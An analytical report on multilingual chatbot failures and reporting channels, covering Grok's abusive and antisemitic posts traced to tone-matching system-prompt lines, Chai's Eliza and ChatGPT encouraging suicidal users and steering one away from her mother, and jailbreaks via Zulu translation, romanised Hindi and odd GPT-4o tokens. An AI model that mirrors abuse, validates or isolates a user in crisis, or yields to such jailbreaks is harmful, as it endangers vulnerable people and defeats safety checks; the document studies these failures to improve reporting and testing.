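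xAI was already removing posts before Poland's government complained. Reuters' *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments* (2025) says the removals began on Tuesday, after complaints from X users and the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) had xAI's first statement by 4:08 a.m. on Wednesday, Turkish time.

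Daily Sabah's *Türkiye launches probe into X's Grok, threatens full access ban* says the court approved the Turkish order "early on Wednesday", probably only hours after xAI's statement. Turkey's transport minister said that officials had met X's representatives and asked for removals, but he didn't say when, so a private Turkish request could have reached X on Tuesday.

### What xAI blamed

xAI wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025). The fault was in the instructions that xAI's software gives the model along with a user's post. The Tuesday update had accidentally brought back some "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones that were still in the code but were no longer supposed to be used.

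The engineers found the harmful lines by *ablation*, which means removing one part of a system and checking whether the problem goes away. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three lines. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending the politically correct. Another told it to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in the reply. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

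xAI said these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values in some cases. It said they also made Grok reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech, and follow earlier posts when it should have refused. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had already shown how readily a model continues a quarrel, and an instruction to match the user's tone requires the model to do so.

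The explanation doesn't account for some of the July posts. If the antisemitic replies began at the weekend, the Tuesday update can't have caused the earliest ones. Engadget also notes that Grok brought up the Nazis unprompted in some replies, so it had no such tone to copy in those cases.

The weekend's instruction about "politically incorrect" claims is an obvious possible cause of the early posts. xAI removed it on Tuesday, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), but did not include it among the three lines it blamed on Friday. The engineers may have removed it as a precaution and later ruled it out through testing. But they were testing for the cause of Tuesday's behavior, and xAI did not publish the results.

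### Whether the March replies were an early warning

The March exchange fits the instruction to reflect a post's tone and language almost exactly. Toka's question, as the BBC quotes it, was in English, but the expletive was in Hindi, and Grok's insults were also in Hindi. If the lines were "deprecated" in July, xAI had presumably used them earlier, plausibly in March. The company did not say when or why it had retired them. Both episodes fell between the launches of Grok 3 in February and Grok 4 on 9 July, so the underlying model may have been much the same.

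Some of the Polish replies fit this explanation too. Grok called Tusk a traitor in response to provocative prompts, but when a user asked neutrally, it attributed the accusation to right-wing media and found "hypocrisy on both sides", according to Polskie Radio's *Musk pulls hateful X posts after AI chatbot lauds Hitler* (2025).

Grok could learn abusive language without an instruction, however. Nikhil Pahwa, who edits the Indian technology policy site MediaNama, told the BBC that Grok had learned from everything on X and so "naturally mirrors the tone" of the platform. On this view, the March abuse came from the training data. The two episodes would then be similar because the same model was trained on the same insults, and removing three lines in July would have reduced the abuse without ending it.

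There was also a difference in how far Grok went along with its users. In March it copied their tone much more readily than their opinions. Waghre (2025), in *X in India*, describes supporters of Modi's party asking loaded questions about who was "anti-Hindu", and Grok often disputing the premise. In July it took over the opinions as well. The charge that Tusk serves German interests is a regular attack by the opposition Law and Justice party, and Grok repeated it as fact. The instruction to treat media viewpoints as biased, which xAI added only that weekend, may have contributed to this. (Waghre's account rests on anecdotes, and people share a chatbot's defiant answers more than its compliant ones.)

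Users provoked Grok in both episodes. Indians swore at it to see what it would do, and a Polish user asked it to retell a crisis in Tusk's marriage in the style of a gangster film. Users also enjoyed the replies in both cases, and on 8 July a headline in the Polish magazine *Wprost* described internet users as "delighted". A person who asks for obscenities and gets them has found out what the system will do but may not want it fixed, so entertaining failures can spread widely without producing many complaints.

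A later case suggests that Grok would still abuse people on request after the July repairs. On 10 March 2026 an X user asked it in German for a vulgar "roast" of Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister, and got one full of expletives. Keller-Sutter filed a criminal complaint for defamation and insult, according to Reuters' *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post* (2026), and prosecutors in Bern opened an investigation, as Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister’s chatbot misogyny complaint* reports. By then xAI had said that it had removed the deprecated code and restructured the whole system, so it is less likely that those three lines caused every abusive reply.

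The Hindi replies were probably an early sign of one part of the July failure, Grok's readiness to answer abuse with abuse in the same language. They did not indicate that it would praise Hitler. xAI could find out more by running Toka's two posts through the March version of Grok, with and without any instruction about tone.

Even a partial warning could have been useful. Software engineers keep *regression tests*, which rerun old failures on each new version to check that they have not come back. A test based on the Indian exchange might have had someone swear at Grok in a dozen languages and count how often it swore back. If xAI had run this test on the Tuesday update before releasing it, the Polish and Turkish abuse would have been hard to miss. But xAI's owner was laughing at the March replies, and the company would have needed to regard them as a fault to build such a test.

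### Hindi in Latin letters

Hindi has its own script, Devanagari, but many people type it in Latin letters on their phones, which linguists call *romanised* text. Romanised Hindi has no official spelling. The word for "very" can appear as "bahut", "bahot", "bohot", "bhot" or "bht", and readers understand all of them. If each word in a three-word insult has five common spellings, the phrase can appear in 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 forms, and a list of forbidden phrases will contain a few of them.

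A filter that learns from examples works better than a word list, but only if its examples include romanised Hindi. Edited Hindi text, such as news articles, is mostly in Devanagari, whereas posts on X contain a lot of slang in Latin letters. A chatbot trained on those posts can therefore write insults that a filter trained on edited text does not recognise.

Many systems also try to identify a post's language before choosing a filter. Romanised Hindi contains words spelled like English ones, including "main" (I), "to" (so) and "the" (were). A short post that mixes these words with real English and a Hindi insult may go to the English filter, which treats the insult as a typo or a name. Similar confusion may have helped the code-switched prompts get past GPT-3.5's safeguards.

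Stricter matching produces false alarms. The Hindi word "sala" means a wife's brother and is also a common mild insult, while in Polish and Spanish "sala" means a hall or living room. A filter that blocked the word everywhere would block harmless uses in all three languages. Converting romanised text back to Devanagari before checking it helps with the spelling but doesn't distinguish the two Hindi meanings, since they share one word in both scripts. The filter has to use the rest of the sentence, and Hindi speakers have to label enough sentences to train it.

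None of this proves that Grok's Hindi got past a filter. xAI did not announce until 8 July that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests that its earlier checks were weak or absent. Grok also swore in Polish and Turkish, which are normally written in Latin letters. Transliterated Hindi, which officials in Delhi asked about, is a real difficulty for filters in general, but it may not have been the problem here. A developer could test its filter by sending it the same insults in Devanagari, in Latin letters and mixed with English, and comparing how many it catches in each form.

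### Governments as a route for complaints

In July, ordinary users and an advocacy group seem to have got xAI's attention before governments did. In its explanation, xAI thanked X users for their feedback but did not say which languages they wrote in. Governments mattered more in March, when users were mostly enjoying themselves and the Indian ministry asked why Grok was doing this. A ministry can insist on a reply in a way that an individual can't. Official sources told PTI that X was "engaging with us", but neither X nor the ministry published an answer.

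Officials also had reasons other than swearing to dislike Grok, though they told Indian newspapers that they objected mainly to the profanity, according to The Wire. Waghre was sceptical, with some cause, as an earlier dispute over Google's Gemini had not involved bad language. In February 2024, Gemini answered that some experts described Modi's policies as fascist, and a minister declared that the reply broke Indian law. Within weeks, the ministry told companies to get permission before offering "unreliable" AI models to Indian users, a demand it withdrew after an outcry.

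The swearing and the political answers went viral within days of each other, so it is unclear from the timing which of them prompted the ministry's inquiry. The government handled Grok more gently than it had handled Gemini, perhaps for diplomatic reasons. The Free Press Journal's *FPJ Analysis* (2025) suggested that Delhi might avoid a fight because it was trying to stay on good terms with Donald Trump, who was threatening tariffs. That same month, X was also in court challenging India's system for ordering the removal of posts.

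Turkey's motives are clearer. *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (Global Voices, 2025) reports that the authorities identified about 50 of Grok's posts and that the court blocked some content but left the chatbot available. The court acted on the grounds that Grok had insulted the president, Atatürk and religious values. Turkish courts also punish people for insulting the president, and in the same month one fined the journalist Furkan Karabay over posts it found insulting to Erdoğan. The court would have had grounds to block a polite but damaging answer about Erdoğan as well as an obscene one, so a developer that treated every blocked post as a model failure would be training its chatbot to avoid criticizing presidents.

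The Polish complaint went through a more independent channel. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister, asked the European Commission to investigate under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires large platforms to limit certain risks. Gawkowski served in the cabinet of the man Grok had insulted most. He also suggested X could be shut down in Poland, which one right-wing website presented as an attack on free speech. But Grok had insulted the opposition leader too, and the decision was up to the Commission.

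A government's list of offensive posts can still be useful to a developer, since it includes dates and examples that somebody has read in the original language. But the selection is biased, because officials collect posts that offend them and have little reason to collect replies that embarrass their opponents. A lab would need native speakers to review the posts against its own rules. It would also need the prompts, which were not always visible next to Grok's replies, as an Indian official complained to the *Hindustan Times*.

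Official involvement can also make users less willing to report failures. According to Waghre, the *Times of India* reported that people whose questions drew "inflammatory" replies might face criminal action. An Indian user who had read this would have good reason to keep a strange Grok reply private, and the developer would not see the kind of public post that had revealed the Hindi abuse.

French prosecutors have taken the strongest action. On 17 November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Two days later the post was still visible and had a million views, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*, and the Paris prosecutor's office added it to an existing investigation of X. Arab News' *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X* reports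 that Grok later posted that the reply was wrong and had been deleted.

Musk did not appear for questioning in April 2026. In May the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, led by investigating judges, and asked them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The case also covers alleged manipulation of X's algorithms and sexual images that Grok generated, so its outcome may reveal little about the Auschwitz post.

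## Crisis conversations in French and Russian

Grok's insults appeared under public posts, but most chatbot conversations are visible only to the user and, if it checks, the company. Relatives and reporters uncovered two conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. One user was a Belgian man who died in early 2023, and the other was a young Ukrainian woman in Poland who survived.

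### Pierre and the chatbot Eliza

On 28 March 2023, the French-language Belgian newspaper La Libre published an interview with a widow it called Claire. Her husband, "Pierre", was a health researcher in his thirties with two young children. He had come to believe that people could not solve climate change and had put his hopes in AI. According to La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), he spent the last six weeks of his life writing to Eliza, a chatbot on an American app called Chai.

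Eliza agreed with nearly everything Pierre wrote. It also told him that his wife and children were dead, and that he and Eliza would "live together, as one person, in paradise". He eventually proposed sacrificing himself if Eliza would save humanity. The chatbot did not try to dissuade him from acting on his suicidal thoughts, according to Belga's *We will live as one in heaven*. Claire read the conversations only after his death, when the family found them on his computer and phone.

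Claire is convinced that Pierre would still be alive without Eliza, and a psychiatrist who saw him occasionally thought so too, but there is no way to check. Pierre had been unwell before he found the app, and about a year earlier Claire had urged him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty sent him home. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, compares his case with that of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old. A coroner found that she died from self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". The analysis argues that Eliza's messages could likewise have contributed to Pierre's death through their cumulative effect over six weeks. Eliza told a frightened man that his family was dead, which is a model failure whether or not it contributed to his death.

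The story reached the press partly by luck. Claire's father saw the Belgian AI expert Mieke De Ketelaere on Flemish television asking technology companies to be more accountable. He emailed De Ketelaere about his son-in-law, and De Ketelaere met the family and introduced them to La Libre. According to The Brussels Times, the family also spoke to Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, in the week before the article appeared.

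### What Chai changed

Chai Research had a handful of employees and, by its own count, five million users. Reporters from another Belgian newspaper, De Standaard, tested the app by creating a chatbot and pretending to be depressed. They report in *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) that the chatbot tried a few times to cheer them up, then encouraged suicide. The app had a filter for sexual content but showed no warning or helpline.

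De Standaard's reporters sent a screenshot to Thomas Rialan, one of Chai's founders, at the end of the week before La Libre's article. A few days later Rialan sent back a screenshot as evidence that the app had displayed a warning "since Monday", presumably 27 March. The warning seems to have started a day before the public heard about Pierre. Rialan's co-founder William Beauchamp linked the warning to Pierre's death, saying in Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) that the team had "worked around the clock" once it heard. De Standaard's screenshot may also have contributed, since it arrived only days before the warning appeared.

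Chai's new feature placed a message about getting help under the chatbot's reply, without necessarily changing the reply. When Vice's reporter tested the app, it still produced very harmful material when explicitly asked. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act*, La Libre found the same problem with Eliza, which recommended self-harm and then displayed the help message. Rialan told Vice that Chai had optimised the model to be "more emotional, fun and engaging". If that training made Eliza so agreeable, a notice under its messages would not have made it less so.

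Michel called the death "a grave precedent" and wanted to establish who was responsible. Neither the government nor Chai appears to have published the results of any inquiry, and nothing suggests that the family received a review of the conversations.

### Viktoria's conversations with ChatGPT

Viktoria was 17 when she moved to Poland with her mother, Svitlana, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In the summer of 2025 she was talking to ChatGPT in Russian for up to six hours a day. Her mental health worsened, she spent time in hospital, and she lost her job. In July she began discussing suicide with the chatbot.

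The BBC's *I wanted ChatGPT to help me* (November 2025) draws on transcripts of what followed. ChatGPT assessed her plan at her request, drafted a note for her to leave, and claimed that a fault in her brain chemistry explained her thoughts. It did not give her an emergency service's number, recommend professional help, or suggest talking to her mother. At times it appeared to correct itself and wrote that it must not describe methods, but it did not keep to this.

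Viktoria says the messages immediately made her more likely to take her own life. She did not act on them, but showed them to Svitlana and then agreed to see a psychiatrist. She told the BBC that her health had improved.

Svitlana complained to OpenAI in July. The company's support team called the messages "absolutely unacceptable" and a violation of its safety standards, so there is no dispute that this was a model failure. It promised an "urgent safety review" that might take days or weeks. When the BBC published its article four months later, the family had received no findings, and OpenAI did not answer the BBC's questions about the results.

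OpenAI told the BBC that Viktoria had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. It said that in October it had improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress and expanded its referrals to professional help. The company did not link these changes to Svitlana's complaint, and by then it had other reasons to make them, including a lawsuit in California.

The silence may have had little to do with Russian. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful ChatGPT answers through OpenAI's form for EU users. Their article is titled *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The researchers had provoked some of the answers by telling ChatGPT that they were for a presentation, which makes the answers less typical but doesn't explain why the reports went unanswered. Svitlana at least got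 a reply, but a complaint about a suicidal user needs a faster route and a firmer deadline than one about a bad translation.

### Before and after the American lawsuits

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | La Libre reports Pierre's death |
| November 2023 | Juliana Peralta, aged 13, dies in Colorado after using chatbots on the app Character.AI |
| October 2024 | A mother in Florida sues Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son |
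| July 2025 | Svitlana complains to OpenAI |
| August 2025 | A Californian couple sues OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son |
| November 2025 | The BBC reports Viktoria's case |

La Libre's article came almost 19 months before the Florida lawsuit, the first of its kind to become widely known. English speakers could learn about Pierre before the lawsuit, though, because Belga and Vice covered his death in English. The OECD's incident entry, *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), is dated 30 March, two days after La Libre's article.

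De Standaard also mentioned an earlier case in which a journalist had got Replika, a companion chatbot that competed with Chai, to advise suicide. Pierre's case showed what could happen when the user was not running a test. It was a public warning to other companies, although Character.AI, which had built its own product, might have said that it could learn little about that product from Chai's failure.

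The OECD entry correctly names the model as GPT-J but also calls Eliza a "ChatGPT-based chatbot". La Libre's article also said Eliza used ChatGPT technology. GPT-J came from EleutherAI, an open-source research group, and had no connection with OpenAI's product. A reader who relied on the ChatGPT description could easily have complained to the wrong company.

Svitlana's complaint reached OpenAI a month before the Californian lawsuit, the best-known English-language case against the company, made similar accusations public. Other complaints about ChatGPT encouraging suicidal users may have arrived even earlier. The public learned of Viktoria's conversations only after the lawsuit, so her case did not alert other families. By June 2026, lawyers in a further case had counted 18 earlier lawsuits against OpenAI by families of people who had died by suicide or attempted it, according to dev.ua,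 a Ukrainian technology site.

### Why nobody compares notes

Hindi speakers who saw Grok swear at one user could tag it and see whether it swore at them too. Eliza's messages to Pierre were private, so nobody could check them this way. Even if another user had received similar messages, neither would have known about the other. A person in crisis would also find it hard to decide that the chatbot is at fault and write to its developer. Pierre trusted Eliza, and Viktoria said that she and ChatGPT had "such a friendly communication".

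The replies can make it less likely that anyone will report them. Dennis Ougrin, a professor of child psychiatry, told the BBC that ChatGPT appeared to encourage an exclusive relationship that left out family and other support. In one message it told Viktoria that if she didn't want to call or write to anyone personally, she could write to it. The chatbot was steering her away from people like her mother, Svitlana, who was among the people most likely to recognise the danger and complain.

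English-speaking families have been just as unaware. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the parents of Sophie Rottenberg, who spent time with her every morning and arranged her medical appointments. They saw her using her phone, but her mother did not realize she was spending hours with a chatbot. Sophie used it mainly for recipes and job applications, but had also told it to act as a therapist called Harry. Juliana Peralta's mother spent months examining her daughter's phone before she understood what had happened on Character.AI, a company she had never heard of.

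In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about one in 670, appeared to express suicidal thoughts. If the rate is the same in every language and about half of users mainly use a language other than English, that half includes about 600,000 of those people each week. Only a fraction of them would receive a dangerous reply, and the estimate doesn't show how many. It does show that OpenAI can search for these conversations itself, while an outsider has to wait for a relative to find one.

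In 2026 OpenAI began letting users name a trusted contact whom ChatGPT can alert if the user mentions self-harm. The Public's *ChatGPT will alert the user's loved ones if they express suicidal thoughts* explains that the alert contains no details of the conversation, to protect the user's privacy. This could help someone like Viktoria by bringing in her mother sooner. But her mother would not learn from the alert that the chatbot had said anything wrong, so the alert alone would not lead to a report of a model failure.

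### Whether language made a difference

Pierre's family and La Libre's readers spoke French, but it isn't clear that Eliza wrote in French, because La Libre does not state which language Pierre typed in. Lovens (2023), in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, interviewed De Ketelaere, who was struck by human-sounding phrases in Eliza's replies. The English version gives one as "Work sucks", which might be the chatbot's own words or a translator's. GPT-J was trained mostly on English text, so the conversation may well have been in English. The use of French therefore helps explain how the case became public more than what Eliza wrote.

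Viktoria certainly used Russian, a high-resource language. ChatGPT's occasional refusals show that some of its safety training worked in Russian. Families who sued over conversations in English describe similar behaviour. In the case dev.ua covered, a young woman allegedly told ChatGPT that crisis hotlines were not helpful, and it agreed with her.

*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) argues that the users who died in Belgium and Florida both probably believed, at least implicitly, that the chatbot could understand an offer and act on a promise. A chatbot presented as a companion can encourage that belief in any language.

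Language could still have had a smaller effect. ChatGPT might have recognised the danger earlier in English, or refused more consistently. OpenAI could test this, with Viktoria's consent, by cutting her conversation off at a particular message, translating it into English, and having the July version write the next reply many times in each language. Clinicians who read both languages would then score the replies without knowing which conversation was the original. The earlier messages need to stay fixed because one different reply near the beginning could change the rest of the conversation.

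A chatbot's tone can vary by language. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that its model Claude was most deferential in Arabic, most cautious in English, and more likely to question users' assumptions in English and Russian. The comparison covers conversations in general, not crisis conversations specifically, and ChatGPT may behave differently.

Language did affect who heard about Viktoria. Her Russian conversation became news through a British broadcaster's English-language investigation, which the Ukrainian outlet dev.ua then relayed in *ChatGPT gave suicide advice to a Ukrainian refugee*. Russian and Ukrainian speakers, the people most likely to have similar conversations, relied on the broadcaster to find hers.

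### Tests of crisis replies in other languages

Current models handle direct statements about suicide better than the models Pierre and Viktoria used. In 2026, Schoene and Canca probed eight chatbots in hundreds of conversations, and most resisted repeated attempts to get around their safeguards on suicide and self-harm, according to Northeastern University. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the research group Transluce also found improvement. But helpful and harmful content increasingly appeared in the same answer, where a model would recommend support while supplying what the user had asked for. Chai's app had similarly shown a helpline message under a harmful reply in 2023.

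There is much less evidence on whether these improvements hold across languages. Anthropic reported minimal language differences for Claude Mythos Preview, but according to *Section 8*, those results come from single-turn tests, which score one reply to one message. Viktoria's conversations lasted hours. The published comparison also combines all kinds of harmful requests, so it doesn't show separate results for suicide and self-harm, even though Anthropic evaluated them as a separate category.

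*Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) tested whether models could detect depression and suicidal thoughts in Arabic, Bengali, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and Thai text, and how machine translation affected the results. Detection matters because a chatbot that misses the danger is unlikely to change its tone. But a model can detect the danger and still answer badly, as ChatGPT seems to have done with Viktoria.

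The most relevant recent test of whole conversations is in Mexican Spanish. In *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), one AI model plays a person seeking help and another judges the finished conversation. The first model improvises from a persona and a short scenario as the chatbot answers. In one scenario, a woman insists that she is just a little tired, but mentions in passing that she has given away her cat and cancelled her therapy because there is "no point". A good chatbot has to respond to what she discloses rather than to her denial.

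The benchmark has 102 scenarios in Mexican Spanish and 38 in American English. Its 19 measures include whether the chatbot detects a crisis, offers suitable services and keeps reassessing the risk as the conversation develops. Chacón Sartori used it to test GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with one conversation per measure for each model, 57 in all. The models' overall scores were within 0.74 points of each other on a ten-point scale, but on single measures they differed by up to six points. An AI judge scored the conversations. Practising psychologists helped write the scoring rules, but no clinicians checked the judge's scores.

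These conversations were in Spanish, so they can't show whether the models would have done better in English. That comparison would be hard to make because scores vary so much between runs. When Chacón Sartori repeated the same test five times, even the steadiest model's score on one crisis measure ranged from 2 to 10. The difference between one good conversation in English and one bad one in Spanish could easily be chance.

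A rough calculation gives an idea of how many conversations a fair comparison needs. If scores typically vary by *s* points around their average and a tester runs *n* conversations in each language, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

*s* × √(2/*n*)

Suppose *s* is 3 points, which is plausible given that range. The tester then needs 72 conversations in each language, for every model and every measure, for a one-point gap between languages to be twice its standard error.

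Even larger comparisons in neighbouring fields can be inconclusive. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* tested three chatbots on questions about diabetes medicines and collected 138 answers each in English and Arabic. Harmful or contradictory advice appeared in 8.0% of the English answers and 13.8% of the Arabic ones, but the difference in safety scores was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.064), so there may or may not be a real gap between the languages.

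### Which helpline to recommend

A chatbot can recognise a crisis, respond kindly and still send the person to a service they can't use. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), which evaluated five models on more than 2,000 messages, warns about wrong helplines and argues that replies should suit the user's location as well as their language. Chacón Sartori's scoring rules require Mexican services for the Mexican scenarios and the American 988 line for the American ones.

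Viktoria's situation was harder because her language did not match her country. A system that chose a helpline by language might have given her a number in Russia, while one that chose by location might have given her a Polish service whose staff spoke no Russian. Belgium has a similar problem within its borders. Belga's article about Pierre lists a Dutch-language suicide line and an English-language helpline, and directs people elsewhere to Find A Helpline, an international directory. A test that pairs each language with a single country will miss this problem, which migrants and refugees are most likely to encounter.

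## Where the first reports went and why safety reporting missed them

Svitlana complained directly to OpenAI about her daughter's conversations with ChatGPT, and four months later the family had still not received any findings. The table compares her complaint with the other cases, with two rows each for Meta's translations and the crisis conversations. The delay is the time between the first dated report and the developer's first visible action.

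| Case | First observer | Language | First report | Route to the developer | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing in India | Deepa Gupta, a user | English | Microsoft's support forum | Direct | About 12 weeks | Limits on conversations, after Americans met the same behaviour |
| GPT-4o's tokens | Tianle Cai and other readers | Chinese | GitHub and social media | Questions from a magazine | No visible action | Later models kept the vocabulary |
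| Weak refusals | Researchers | Zulu and others | A message to OpenAI | Direct | Unknown | Some later models had the same weakness |
| Instagram profiles | A friend of ytkingkhan | Arabic | A TikTok video | The video or other complaints | About 3 hours | Corrected, cause never explained |
| False death notice | The chief minister's office | Kannada | An email to Meta | Direct, and the press | 1–2 days | Partly corrected |
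| Grok's insults | Toka, a user | Hindi | Posts on X | Questions from India's IT ministry | Nearly 4 months | No visible change before July |
| Chai's Eliza | A widow, Claire | French | An interview with La Libre | Reporters, and possibly others | Days | A help notice under unchanged replies |
| ChatGPT in Poland | Viktoria's mother | Russian | A complaint to OpenAI | Direct | No findings after 4 months | General changes that OpenAI did not link to the complaint |

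Half of these reports went straight to the developer, so the lack of a route to the company can explain why safety reporting missed at most the other half. Even in that half, Cai and Toka may not have thought of their posts as reports. Language doesn't predict the delay well either. Gupta complained in English and waited 12 weeks, while the chief minister's office complained about Kannada and got a partial fix in a day or two.

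None of the eight reports is known to have gone through a channel for reporting faults in a model's behaviour. Such channels exist, and their rules show how similar reports would be handled now.

### Reporting a bad answer

According to OpenAI's help centre, a ChatGPT user can press thumbs-down under a message, choose "Select an issue" and then "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI also has a web form, *Report Content*, where it asks for links to the content if they are available. It asks people who think the content is illegal to explain why and, if possible, name the law it breaks, and it warns that it may not be able to act without enough information. To name the law, Svitlana, a Ukrainian in Poland using an American company's chatbot in Russian, would have had to work out which country's law applied.

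According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, people can report a shared conversation without signing in. This helps a user's relatives, but only if the user created a link to the conversation. The Malay version of that page is in English, under a notice that no Malay translation is available yet. OpenAI's Slovak release notes, *ChatGPT — Poznámky k vydaniu* (2026), are labelled as a machine translation. In June 2025 Anthropic offered its help centre in eleven languages, including Russian and Indonesian but not Hindi, Arabic, Turkish or Polish.

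Users can't tell from a company's choice of help page translations which languages its staff can read. OpenAI doesn't state on its form which languages its reviewers read, so a Kannada speaker whose English is weaker has to guess which of the two languages to write in.

Some faults affect only people who use a product in a language other than English. In *Can't sent message to ChatGPT (March 2024)* (2024), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that an update had broken ChatGPT for anyone who had set it to another language, and that the only remedy was to switch to English. The user also complained that no ChatGPT staff seemed to be reading the many messages about it. This is one person's account, but it resembles what happened to Gupta's thread on Microsoft's forum.

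Where someone lives also affects which reporting routes they can use. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* describes reporting, appeals and transparency reports for people in the EU, and Anthropic's *Online Safety Contacts* gives them a dedicated email address. OpenAI has a separate complaint form that only UK users may use. People in India or Nigeria have the general routes. Where a company doesn't offer its product, people have no reporting button in the product to use. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China in May 2024, and Cai, who posted the list of Chinese tokens, was at Princeton.

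### What bug bounties leave out

Many companies run *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for finding faults in their systems. These programmes have published rules, people who sort the reports and often a promised reply, so they are the most organised way for an outsider to report a problem to a developer. But they mostly exclude the kinds of failure in the table above.

| Company | Where to send a harmful answer | Treatment in the public bounty |
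|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thumbs-down menu or web form | Excludes jailbreaks; considers direct paths to user harm case by case |
| Anthropic | Email | Excludes all model content, including jailbreaks and hallucinations |
| Google | Feedback button in the product | Excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues |
| xAI | Email to its safety team | Separate programme for security faults |

OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. It won't pay, for example, for jailbreaks that make a model use rude language, which is close to what Indian users got Grok to do. It also excludes information that is easy to find with a search engine. The Zulu translations that defeated GPT-4's refusals were also jailbreaks, as was one use of GPT-4o's Chinese tokens. Zhengyang Geng, the Carnegie Mellon student, told MIT Technology Review that after he fed the model some of these tokens, it began to answer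 a request about making a bomb. A separate safety mechanism blocked such answers only when they were almost complete.

Viktoria's conversations might have qualified, because OpenAI will consider flaws that lead directly to user harm. But it also wants "actionable, discrete remediation steps", and no single step would make a model behave well through six hours of conversation.

Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 direct outsiders to a separate email address for model problems, and its *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* adds a form for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. Translation into Zulu was arguably one, but the form is only for techniques that draw out information about biological threats.

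Google told researchers to keep reporting jailbreaks and alignment issues "via in-product feedback", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the company does not consider a reward programme the right way to handle them. This is reasonable, because a bounty works best for a flaw that an engineer can find and fix and the company can pay for once, and a general tendency to agree with despairing users is a different sort of problem. But it means that researchers report these problems through the same feedback channel as teenage users.

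xAI gives one address for prompt injection and jailbreaks and another for security bugs. On xAI's *Trust & Safety* page the company promises to take every report seriously, without naming a time limit or any languages. Meta's users can rate translations and react to chatbot answers.

Developers also want reports they can reproduce. Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. OpenAI requires *prompt injections*, hidden instructions that hijack a user's AI agent, to work at least half the time. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so many bad replies would fail such a test. Suppose a message draws a dangerous reply once in 20 attempts. An investigator who tries it five times has a chance of

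1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 23%

of seeing the reply even once, and will usually conclude that nothing is wrong. If 10,000 people send a similar message in a week, about 500 of them will get the dangerous reply.

Anthropic also bars residents of countries under US sanctions from its bounty. This changes little for the failures discussed here, because the bounty doesn't cover model content and the company doesn't apply this restriction to emailed safety reports.

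### Waiting for an answer

OpenAI tells people who use its web form to expect confirmation that it received their report. If it acts, it notifies the owner of the content, who may not be the person who complained. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) submitted its 20 reports on 17 September 2025 and received one reply a week later, which did not indicate which report it answered. The prompts that CCDH published were in English, so the lack of other replies had nothing to do with a language OpenAI could not read. Ordinary users may do better, since 20 reports from one account on one day might look like duplicates or a test.

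Anthropic's bounty has a firmer promise, an acknowledgement within three business days. A person reporting a frightening conversation by email gets no such deadline.

Meta had tried to speed up reports from outside the English-speaking world through its Trusted Partner programme, which let selected civil society groups flag dangerous posts directly to the company. Internews, a non-profit that supports local media and was itself a partner, reviewed the programme in 2023. Many partners reported waiting months for a response, even on urgent matters. Groups in Ukraine could expect an answer within about 72 hours, while some reports from Ethiopia about the war in Tigray went unanswered for months.

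These partners knew the local languages, had a direct contact and reported often, so unclear complaints from strangers can't explain Meta's slow response. Meta most likely had too few people on this work and assigned those it had to the war that Western governments were watching. People wrote the posts in this case, and removing a post is simpler than retraining a model. If Meta was slow at the easier task, a priority lane for model failures would probably need its own staff to do better.

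### When a low rating means the wrong thing

Pressing thumbs-down is the easiest way to complain and requires no shared language, but it can mislead the developer. According to a popular story, ChatGPT stopped using Croatian because Croatian users rated its answers too harshly. *Lost in Translation*, a blog post by the translation company Ciklopea, repeats the story as one circulating in "the AI community" and gives no source. People have credited it to *ChatGPT and the Art of Post Training* (Schulman and Zoph, 2025), a talk at Stanford on 28 January 2025 by two former leaders of OpenAI's post-training work. The talk's abstract mentions fine-tuning, alignment problems and factual accuracy, but not Croatian. The story remains hearsay without the speakers' own words or OpenAI's data to support it.

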